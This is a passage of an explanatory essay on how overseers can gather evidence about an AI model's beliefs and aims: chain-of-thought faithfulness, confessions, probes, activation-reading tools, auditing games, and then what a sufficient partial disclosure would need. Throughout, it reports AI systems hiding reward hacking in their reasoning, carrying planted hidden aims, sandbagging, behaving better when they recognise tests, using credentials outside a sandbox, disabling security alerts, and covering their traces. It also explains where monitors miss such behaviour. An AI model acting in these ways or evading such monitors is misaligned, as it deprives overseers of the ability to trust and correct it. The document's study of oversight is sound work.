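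In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention what influences their answers. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Others told the model that it had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. When a hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude's did in 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%.

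If the models never credited a hint they hadn't used, silence about a hint is evidence that it wasn't used, with a likelihood ratio of 1/0.75, or 1.33, for Claude and 1.64 for R1. At stakes of 100 to 1 with a 10% prior, overseers need a ratio of 11, so they learn very little from the silence. Claude's silent chains were longer on average than the ones that mentioned the hint, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission. Chen and colleagues also trained models in six environments where the scoring rewarded a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to take the reward on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

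Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes asking models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, so the arguments can't have decided the answers. GPT-4o mini did something like this in 13% of pairs, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first.

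The hint test may understate how much chains of thought reveal, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. METR, the evaluation nonprofit, repeated the test in 2025 with hints that took some work to decipher, and found that models nearly always wrote out that work. In an earlier OpenAI study of models that cheated on programming tasks, which also take a lot of reasoning, a monitor that could read the chain of thought caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%. If neither monitor raised false alarms, a clean result from the first is 20 times as likely when a model hasn't cheated as when it has, and a clean result from the second is 2.5 times as likely.

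In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain why a language model needs to write out its reasoning for some tasks but not others. A model computes each token in one pass through its layers. It can pass results forward to later tokens, but only into higher layers, so the number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence. To take more steps, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in at the first layer. For a hard enough task, the text is therefore part of the computation. For easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because training made it tend to do so.

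A chain of thought can also be useful to a monitor without describing the model's computation exactly. Conversely, *Lie to Me* (2026) notes in its review of earlier studies that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* gives monitors a score equal to $d(1-f)$, the detection rate times the share of sound cases that pass. But overseers need both rates, because monitors with the same score can have different likelihood ratios. If a monitor detects 90% of faults and passes 90% of sound cases, it scores 0.81, and a clean result is 9 times as likely for a sound case as for a faulty one. A monitor that detects 81% of faults and raises no false alarms has the same score, but its ratio is only about 5.3.

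Korbak and colleagues called monitorability fragile. Models' reasoning might become less readable as developers train them for longer on results alone, and a new design might let them reason at length in activations instead of words. The researchers wanted developers to measure each model's monitorability, publish the measurements and consider them when deciding whether to deploy it.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than its predecessors could. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, which is available to all users, so the finding isn't limited to a restricted product. The best argument for reading chains of thought is that models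 need them for hard tasks, and models now need them for fewer tasks, though a model that solves a problem without written reasoning isn't necessarily hiding anything. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* adds that Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 has stronger covert capabilities, but doesn't consider them strong enough to undermine its case that the model is safe.

### Asking the model

A model has little reason to admit a fault if the admission lowers its reward. OpenAI tried to remove this problem in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published in December 2025. After a version of GPT-5 answered a prompt, the researchers asked it for a separate confession listing the instructions it was supposed to follow, how well it had followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. Another model judged the confession and rewarded it only for honesty. The confession did not affect the reward for the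 original answer, so a model that cheated could admit it without losing reward.

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it both misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The miss rate, meaning the share of misbehaviour it failed to confess, is that figure divided by how often it misbehaved. If it misbehaved in half of all cases, the miss rate was 8.8%. Assuming no false alarms, a report of no misbehaviour was then about 11 times as likely when the model had behaved as when it had misbehaved. If it misbehaved in a fifth of cases, the miss rate was 22% and such a report was 4.5 times as likely.

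A model can confess only what it recognises as a fault. OpenAI found that many failures to confess came from genuine confusion, as when a model misread an instruction and believed it had complied. The judge's knowledge also limits the method. If a model misstated its reason for recommending a supplier, and the judge couldn't tell, training would reward the false confession as much as a true one. Confessions may therefore reveal broken rules better than they reveal values.

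It is also unclear whether models can observe their own internal states at all. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When they asked how it had added the numbers, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had probably learned that explanation from human-written text, separately from learning to add.

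Lindsey did a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the activations associated with a concept, added them to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 3%. Self-reports are therefore much better evidence when they reveal something than when they don't. The model is at least about 7 times as likely to report an injected thought when there is one as when there isn't, but at most 1.25 times as likely to report nothing when there is none as when there is one.

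### Probes

Overseers can avoid relying on a model's words by reading its activations. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from, say, honest and dishonest answers, and find weights that separate the two groups. For a new answer with activations $h$, the probe computes

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research tested linear probes for deception on Llama 3.3 70B. In one scenario, the model concealed insider trading. With the threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers. A clean result is therefore about 20 to 99 times as likely for an ordinary conversation as for a deceptive answer, and an alarm is about 95 to 99 times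 as likely for a deceptive answer as for an ordinary conversation.

Those are good figures, but the researchers still considered the probes too weak to be a robust defence. One reason for caution is that serious deception may be rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, the probe will raise about 100 false alarms for each true one, and someone has to investigate every alarm by other means. A probe may also miss kinds of lie absent from its training examples. *Liars' Bench* (2025) tested several lie detectors on seven sets of lies and honest answers and found that they consistently missed certain types of lie, especially those that nobody could identify from the transcript alone.

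Without real examples of an agent planning a theft, a bank would have to train a probe on examples from staged thefts or from a model told to act dishonestly. A real plan might produce different activations.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a tool that doesn't need labelled examples. The Jacobian lens shows which words a model's activations are disposing it to say, either now or later on. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the model's activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Researchers calculate how a small change in these activations would change the activations in the final layer, at that token and every later one, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

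$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

They can then multiply any activations from that layer by $J_\ell$ and convert the result into a score for each word, as the model does with its final layer. Averaging matters because almost any activation might happen to affect a particular word in one prompt, and the average picks out activations that tend to bring up the word across many contexts.

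Each word in the model's vocabulary corresponds to a direction in the activations. Only a fairly small number of these are strongly active at once, and Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few of them the "J-space". For instance, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code containing a bug, the lens displayed words showing that the model had detected the bug before it wrote anything.

The researchers can test whether a model uses these representations by swapping two of them. They measure how strongly the activations point towards "spider" and towards "ant", swap the two amounts, and change nothing else. If the model was silently using "spider" to work out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the swap should change its answer from eight to six. Anthropic reports that patterns in the J-space do have causal effects on tasks that need this kind of silent reasoning. The model can also use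 a single pattern in several ways, such as recalling the capital, currency or continent once "France" is active. These results are good evidence of what Herrmann and Levinstein call use, and questionnaires about values mostly don't provide such evidence.

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that exploited biases in its training rewards, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. These words would give an investigator useful leads, but calculating a likelihood ratio would also require knowing how often they appear in well-behaved models, which might represent "trick" when helping someone write a magic show.

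In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it might show "steal" but not "steal only when no one is auditing". In roughly the first third of the layers, its results are mostly noise. The J-space also contains only a small part of a model's processing. When researchers suppressed it, Claude still conversed normally and recalled simple facts, though it struggled with complex reasoning. A harmful habit that had become as automatic as grammar might never appear in the J-space.

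### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two modified copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations for one token and writes a description of them. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. The method judges the description by how closely the reproduced activations match the originals.

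Training improves both copies by reducing the difference between the original activations $h$ and the reconstruction $\hat h$. The researchers measure success by the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions capture:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat h\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Their NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so a description of a few hundred words captures most of the variation but leaves a good deal out.

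This objective does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers therefore started the verbaliser on ordinary summaries of text, because some early runs without this step ended in gibberish even as the reconstructions improved. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

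The descriptions still contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean royal history, for example, an NLA might name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were right about general themes more often than about details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the text the model was reading. An overseer mostly wants to know about the model's aims, and claims about aims can't be checked against that text.

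One experiment came close to editing a belief. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code in its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, although the reward did appear in the NLA's descriptions. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at one token. This made the model much more likely to give an odd number, which suggests that the description had captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour was brittle, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

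*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can identify what a model represents but don't explain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede part of this, since an NLA describes what the activations contain at one point, not how the network produced them. They add that the verbaliser is a black box and might draw conclusions the original model never drew. Identifying a model's aim may be enough for an overseer, but only if the NLA didn't invent it.

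NLAs are also slow. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens, and overseers have to choose which parts to read. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tries to make NLAs faster by averaging activations over stretches of text, and to reduce unsupported claims by training against them. It also introduces tests closer to an auditor's work, such as whether an NLA reveals that a model internally represents having made something up.

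### Auditing models with a planted aim

An auditing game tests the whole process of investigation. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a secret aim. They first trained it on invented research documents claiming that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, share 52 biases, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

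Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had access to its weights and training data found the aim. The fourth could only talk to it and failed.

The game's results are strong evidence that access matters to auditors, but weak evidence of how often auditors succeed. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, since teams with that rate would all succeed about 5% of the time. At that rate, even if auditors never raise false alarms, a clean audit is only 1.6 times as likely for a sound model as for a flawed one. The game couldn't measure false alarms, because no team had a sound model to investigate.

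Later games used AI agents as auditors, which made many more trials possible. Bricken and colleagues reported in July 2025 that a single agent found the root cause of the same model's behaviour in 13% of attempts, and that the rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the results of many investigations. Assuming no false alarms, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1.15 for the single agent and 1.7 for the combined investigations.

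Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with agents that could use an NLA. Bricken's agents had relied on the training data, either directly or through a tool trained on it, but the new agents could find the root cause without that data. A typical successful agent would get the model to put chocolate in a recipe, apply the NLA to the answer, and find descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The NLA improved the success rate even for agents that had all the training data.

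This result has limits. The NLA found the general aim when the researchers applied it just before the model's midpoint but not two-thirds of the way through, so auditors who chose the wrong layer would have missed the aim. When agents could search only the early training texts, which included the invented documents, searching worked so well that the NLA added nothing. The NLA also didn't help agents find many more of the model's individual biases.

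*AuditBench* (2026) extends the method to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. Its investigating agent did best with tools that only converse with a model. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent. Models that learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. The model in the original game learned its aim from documents, so results on that model may overstate how well auditing works.

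*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, for instance to seem less dangerous. One team prepared five models, some sandbagging and some sound, and another team couldn't reliably tell which were which. Talking to the models failed because the sandbaggers imitated weaker models convincingly. Methods that used the models' internals looked more promising but were prone to false alarms. The likelihood ratios for games without sound models are therefore best-case figures.

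### When a model recognises the test

Nearly all these results come from situations that researchers constructed, and a model may recognise them as tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their NLA to measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They used it to describe the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to being in a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test. They also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, both about designing tests.

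This measure is rough. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of transcripts by chance, and a result of 2 out of 50 is consistent with a true rate as high as 14%. The measure can also miss recognition that is plain from the text. In a scenario that tested whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model's written reasoning revealed suspicion more often than the NLA did, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant passage.

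The measure rose, as it should, when the researchers strengthened activations associated with being tested, and fell when they weakened them. When they made the prompts more realistic, it fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations they tried. Even the critique *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that these checks support the measure. So the NLA can probably show that one test is more obvious than another, but not how often a model believes it is being tested.

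Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 often recognised tests and reasoned about grading, and didn't always say so. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored them for whether recognising a test had shaped something the model did. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether recognising tests made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

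The complaint matters for one of Anthropic's most encouraging results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic put models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep them away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. If Mythos 5.2 had suspected a test in 43% of the scenarios and never broken out in those, its rate in the others would be 3.1/0.57, or 5.4%, which would still be a great improvement. If it had suspected a test in 90% of them, the same calculation would give 31%. The 43% comes from different transcripts, so it doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth.

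Researchers can estimate how much a model's behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested by suppressing that recognition. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space sometimes contained words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests, and that removing these representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. This is direct evidence that recognising a test can make a model look safer than it is, though removing a representation may also have other effects on the model.

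A model's beliefs about a test can also make it behave worse in the test than in real use. In its 3 December 2026 account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI suggests that models' beliefs about a test's purpose may help explain why some heeded warnings more often in real use than in tests. For example, a model that thought a scenario was testing persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

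OpenAI tries to make its tests harder for models to recognise by starting from real, de-identified conversations and having a new model continue them. If the task requires tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the files and a record of the original session. Inconsistencies in these responses can still reveal that the setting is artificial, and newer models may recognise settings that earlier ones did not. The company also monitors its own internal use of the models. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too. This monitoring covers real work, but it can miss things, and safeguards that block an action also prevent researchers from learning what the model would have done next.

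### Which methods fail together

Suppose two methods each miss a fraction $m$ of faulty models and never raise false alarms. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the fraction that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

If each method misses 20% of faults ($m$ = 20%), two clean results have a combined ratio of 25 when the methods' misses are independent. The ratio falls to 8.3 if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, and to 5, the same as for one method, if both methods miss exactly the same faults.

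To estimate how correlated the methods' failures are, researchers would have to run several methods on the same large set of faulty models and count the faults that all of them missed. Chains of thought and self-reports probably often fail together, because the same model writes both and training that makes one look acceptable can affect the other. Rewarding confessions separately should weaken this link but can't remove it, since a model with a reason to hide an aim in its reasoning has the same reason to hide it in a confession.

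Reading a model's activations and reading its written reasoning each reveal some things that the other misses. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that inserted code to give itself permission to edit a file, then removed the traces and called this innocent tidying. A verbaliser of the same kind as an NLA's described the removal as a "cleanup to avoid detection". In the blackmail scenario, however, the written reasoning revealed suspicion that the NLA missed.

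However, the methods that read activations are less independent of the model's text than they look. The Jacobian lens finds what a model is disposed to say, and an NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study. So a fault that the model can't put into words could go unnoticed in its chain of thought, its confession, the lens's output and perhaps the NLA's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a planted backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. A model may be unable to state the trigger even though mechanistic methods can find it. A probe might also detect the behaviour, but only if somebody had suitable examples to train it on. Searching the training data doesn't depend on what the model can say, but it is little help in finding an aim that arose from the rewards and that no document describes.

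If a harmful aim stays inactive because the model recognises a test, all the methods that depend on the model's current activity can fail at the same time. It will behave well, its reasoning will be innocent and it will have nothing to confess. Its activations may reveal that it recognised the test, which is a reason to distrust the result, but they may not reveal the aim. Records of real use are much less affected by this problem, so after a test finds nothing wrong, they add more evidence than another analysis of the same test would.

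The measured detection rates also share a weakness. Most come from tests on faults that researchers planted themselves, often with invented documents or direct instructions to deceive. Aims that arise by accident in ordinary training may be harder to find, as aims learned from demonstrations were in *AuditBench*. If so, the true rates will be lower for several methods at once.

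## What a partial but sufficient disclosure would contain

Even overseers with much better methods would have to decide what to look for and what to report. Suppose a water company is considering whether to let an AI agent open and close a dam's gates without asking anyone. The company doesn't need to know what the agent believes about French grammar. It does need to know what the agent would do if heavy rain were coming and stored water was worth a lot as electricity. A disclosure of the agent's beliefs and values would be sufficient for this decision if it met six conditions:

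1. Coverage: it includes every belief and value that would change the decision.
2. Accuracy: what it includes is true of the agent.
3. Independent choice: the inspectors, not the agent or its developer, choose what to examine.
4. Exclusion: it rules out named classes of dangerous aims.
5. Known error: it includes its own error rate and blind spots.
6. Renewal: the inspectors update it when the agent changes.

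Most parts of this list come from other people, though none of them proposes the whole list. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, as Ganapini explains in *Transparency as design publicity* (2021), want designers to disclose a system's goals, the values they built into it, the tradeoffs they made and how well the system did in tests. This is close to coverage, but a trained agent may also have values that nobody built in. Exclusion adapts Hubinger's worst-case transparency, and known error follows Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities and let other people decide what to do about them.

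### Six disclosures that fail

A condition belongs on the list if a disclosure could meet the other five and still be no good to the company.

A disclosure can be accurate and honest about its gaps but still have too little coverage. Inspectors might choose their own test cases, report accurately how the agent weighs floods against electricity sales, and find no aim of deceiving or harming anyone. They might also admit that they didn't examine its beliefs about people downstream. But the agent believes the campsite below the dam is empty in winter, and it is open all year. The company therefore lacks a fact that would have led it to refuse the agent.

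A report could instead cover the campsite and everything else that matters, but get many of the answers wrong. Suppose the inspectors' method misreads three beliefs in ten, and they say so. Their report puts the agent's estimate of how long the gates take to open at 4 minutes, when the agent really believes 40. The inspectors used a better method to search for dangerous aims, so exclusion isn't the problem. The company knows that about 30% of the entries on beliefs are false, but not which ones. (Accuracy here means being right about the agent. If the agent is wrong about the campsite, an accurate report records its mistake.)

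A sufficient disclosure has to give the company the facts it needs and reason to believe them. A complete and true report can fail to give that reason if the agent chose the evidence. Suppose an honest agent picks out 500 of its past decisions, and the inspectors work out from them everything the company needs to know. A dishonest agent with 500 respectable decisions to show could have obtained the same report, so the company has no reason to believe it. The same problem arises if the developer picks the cases.

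Exclusion is useful even when a report covers every relevant value, because a list of what the agent wants doesn't show that anyone looked for other aims. Doctors record "no penicillin allergy" for the same reason. Even if a patient's notes list every allergy she has, a doctor who doesn't see penicillin there can't tell whether she is free of that allergy or nobody asked. For the dam, the inspectors might check whether the agent aims to hide information from staff, resist an engineer who tries to take over, gain powers outside its job, or help an outsider, such as an electricity trader who would profit from knowing when the water will flow.

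If the inspectors find no dangerous aims, the company still needs to know how often their search misses them. A clean result from a search that misses 1% of dangerous aims is much stronger evidence than one from a search that misses half, but both could produce the same report on an agent that has none. The inspectors should also describe the planted faults they used to measure this rate and list any conditions they never tested, such as a flood at night with the phone lines down.

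Finally, a report that was sufficient in March may be out of date by June. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a static document describes a changing system at only one moment. The developer might retrain the agent, or the company might rewrite its instructions, let it keep notes from one day to the next, or connect it to a second dam. Inspectors would only need to recheck what each change could affect. If the agent were connected to a second dam, they would need to find out what it believes about the new valley and search again for aims that its wider powers might bring out.

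Meeting all six conditions still wouldn't show that the agent is safe to use. A bug in how it converts metres to feet is neither a belief nor a value, and the same is true of the fault that made the factory's agent order 10,000 pumps. The company also needs ordinary tests of competence.

### Knowing what is relevant

The main objection to partial disclosure is that inspectors would seemingly have to look at everything before they could be sure that nothing they left out would change the decision. If so, a partial disclosure is trustworthy only when somebody already has a full one.

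Safety engineers deal with a similar problem by starting from the possible losses. They write an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a defined use in a defined setting, with the evidence and assumptions set out. Britain's offshore oil industry formally adopted such cases after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from safety to ethics, with a robo-taxi service in a city centre as its example. Transparency plays a supporting role in the argument by helping people judge whether using a system is just, beneficial, free of unjustified harm and respectful of human autonomy.

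For the dam, the engineers would note that a flood requires a large release of water at the wrong time. The agent might cause a flood because it believed nobody was downstream, misjudged how fast the river rises, or wanted something the release would bring about. Inspectors can write down these possibilities before they look at any activations. They may forget some, but other people can read the written argument and see what is missing. Porter and colleagues want the people a system affects to help build its assurance case, and the owner of the campsite would probably have noticed the omission at once.

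Inspectors can also study a random sample of the agent's decisions, without deciding beforehand what to look for, to find properties that nobody thought to search for. A sample will tend to miss a belief that influences very few decisions. A search for a specific property can find even an aim that has never affected a decision, but only if the search method works and somebody thought to look for that aim.

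Limits on the agent's task also answer the objection. Suppose the gates can't open more than a tenth of the way without an engineer's key, and a release of that size can't flood the valley. Most of the agent's false beliefs about the valley then can't do serious harm, so inspectors don't need to know what they are. The limit must not depend on the agent's cooperation, so a mechanical lock is better than an instruction. A software barrier is less reliable the better the agent is at getting around it.

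These answers don't rule out an aim or belief that is too rare to appear in a sample, unlike anything people have named, and able to cause a disaster with the powers the agent has. Tightening the agent's limits can reduce this risk, but the objection is right that the company can't show that no such aim or belief exists. If the remaining risk is too large given the stakes, the company should not let the agent operate the gates.

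Even seeing everything might not reveal a dangerous belief, because someone with a printout of the agent's ten million beliefs would still have to recognise it. If she could describe the belief in advance, she could search for it without the printout. Seeing everything would help most with beliefs that people would recognise but couldn't have described beforehand. That is a good reason to let inspectors look wherever they like, but not to put everything in the disclosure. Tax inspectors need to be able to open any drawer in an office, but most of the papers in it never appear in their report.

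### What laws and companies already ask for

The European Union's AI Act also doesn't require full transparency, even for the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 13*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires such a system to be "sufficiently transparent" that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, any foreseeable risks, and how people can oversee it. The instructions must also cover maintenance, software updates and any changes the provider has planned.

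The instructions required by Article 13 partly cover known error and renewal. They do much less for exclusion, because they state the provider's purpose for the system, and a trained agent may pursue a different goal. The provider also writes the instructions, so Article 13 doesn't by itself let independent inspectors choose what to examine.

No provider has to comply with it yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws regulate. Medical devices are in the later group, according to Taylor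 Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, which adds that the technical standards and guidance for complying weren't ready.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she has a right to an explanation from which she can understand which of her data the firm used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The court added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

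The Austrian court had asked, in effect, whether she could demand an exhaustive explanation. Its expert thought she should get the mathematical formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check it. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, since neither is concise and intelligible enough. A short disclosure can therefore meet the requirement for this audience even when a very full one does not.

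If Dun & Bradstreet believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to hand that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. This is a sensible way to divide a disclosure between audiences, but the ruling has little to do with stakes. The customer stood to lose a cheap phone contract, and Dun & Bradstreet owed her an explanation because she had a right to contest the decision. The judges did not have to decide how much evidence a firm needs before it relies on a system.

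Anthropic makes a different distinction in its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants the model to have. Claude may decline to share information about itself, but it may not pursue hidden agendas. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a related rule that Claude need not give its reasons for refusing a task, but should make clear that it isn't helping rather than do poor work while implying that this is its best. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, thezvi quotes one of Anthropic's reasons, which is that as AI systems become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what the systems tell them about themselves and the world.

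An open refusal does less damage than a concealed one because people know something is missing and can look for it elsewhere. If Claude tells a customer it won't discuss its instructions, she can ask the company that wrote them. But a model with a hidden agenda could also openly refuse to discuss itself. Letting a model openly withhold information therefore suits a conversation with a customer better than an inspection, where the model shouldn't decide what to leave out.

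In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies, with access that the public won't have. An evaluator who can open any file and request any test can choose for herself what to examine, and if she stays long enough she will notice when a model changes. Embedding could therefore help most with independent choice and renewal, which are hard to achieve through published documents. It will help much less if the company decides which files she sees or which findings she can publish.

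GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under Anthropic's safety policy, an independent reviewer examines the company's risk report on a highly capable model if the company deems the report significantly redacted. It would be better to let the reviewer decide whether the redactions are significant, so that Anthropic doesn't judge its own. Since the public has to rely on people who see more than it does, evaluators should also publish what access they had, how often their methods fail and what kinds of information they left out.

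### Different uses, different disclosures

Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. Each participant picked the three most useful kinds of information for a low-stakes case, then for a higher-stakes one. When users imagined asking about their health, the share who wanted to know the limits on what the system should be used for rose from 12% to 44%. Among builders choosing a model for a product, the share who picked at least one item such as audits or training data rose from 56% to 77%.

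Because everyone picked exactly three items each time, the survey can't show whether people want more transparency when more is at stake. It does suggest that they want a different kind, though some of the change may come from the task rather than the stakes, since the builders were judging an answer in the first case and comparing models in the second. Smith and colleagues also found that only 29% of users had heard of or used system cards, the reports in which developers describe a model's tests and limitations, compared with 73% of builders. A developer can therefore publish a thorough card without informing most of its customers.

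Another study estimated how far AI could help with each of more than 20,000 tasks in a US database of occupations. The researchers sorted the tasks into 100 groups, but their conclusions about transparency rest on the 16 tasks they examined closely. They asked whether each of these involved direct contact with people and whether a mistake could injure or distress someone. A teacher who marks work with an AI system, for example, should tell students how she uses it and how accurate it is, and let them contest a mark, but she needn't explain how the system works.

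The researchers wanted much more from a pharmacy that uses AI to read handwritten prescriptions and suggest substitutes. They thought it should record the system's inputs and outputs, give a reason for each substitute, tell the patient that AI was involved, and make the data and source code available to regulators. These are their own judgements, and they didn't test whether anybody makes better decisions with this information. But they make the useful point that what people disclose about a system should depend on the job it does.

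### A hospital's medicines

Suppose an AI system suggests which medicines a hospital should order, and a pharmacist decides whether to place the orders. It suggests 400 packs of an antibiotic, although the hospital normally uses 50 a week. The pharmacist needs to know the stock level, forecast ward use and expected delivery date used to calculate that figure. She also needs to know how the system weighs the danger of running out against the cost of throwing away expired stock. One sentence may be enough, such as "The suggestion is based on a forecast pneumonia outbreak and would otherwise have been 60 packs."

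The pharmacist can check this by counting the packs on the shelf and ringing the local public health office. Every month, she could also pick 50 past suggestions at random and compare the forecasts with what the wards used, which would give her an error rate. The most obvious dangerous aim for such a system is favouring a particular drug company, so the hospital should test for that with cases of its own choosing, and test again after each update. The developer can keep the weights secret, and nobody needs to know how the network works or what else it has learned. All this depends on the pharmacist reading the suggestions, because if she approves every one out of habit, the system is in effect placing the orders.

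Now suppose the hospital lets the system place orders of up to £5,000 each, and £20,000 a day in total, with approved suppliers. If an auditor reviews the orders once a week, the system can misspend at most £140,000 before anyone notices, which makes many of its beliefs about prices matter less. But a spending cap doesn't limit the harm from orders the system fails to place, and a patient may die if the hospital runs out of insulin. So the hospital also needs an alarm, outside the system's control, that goes off when an essential medicine runs low.

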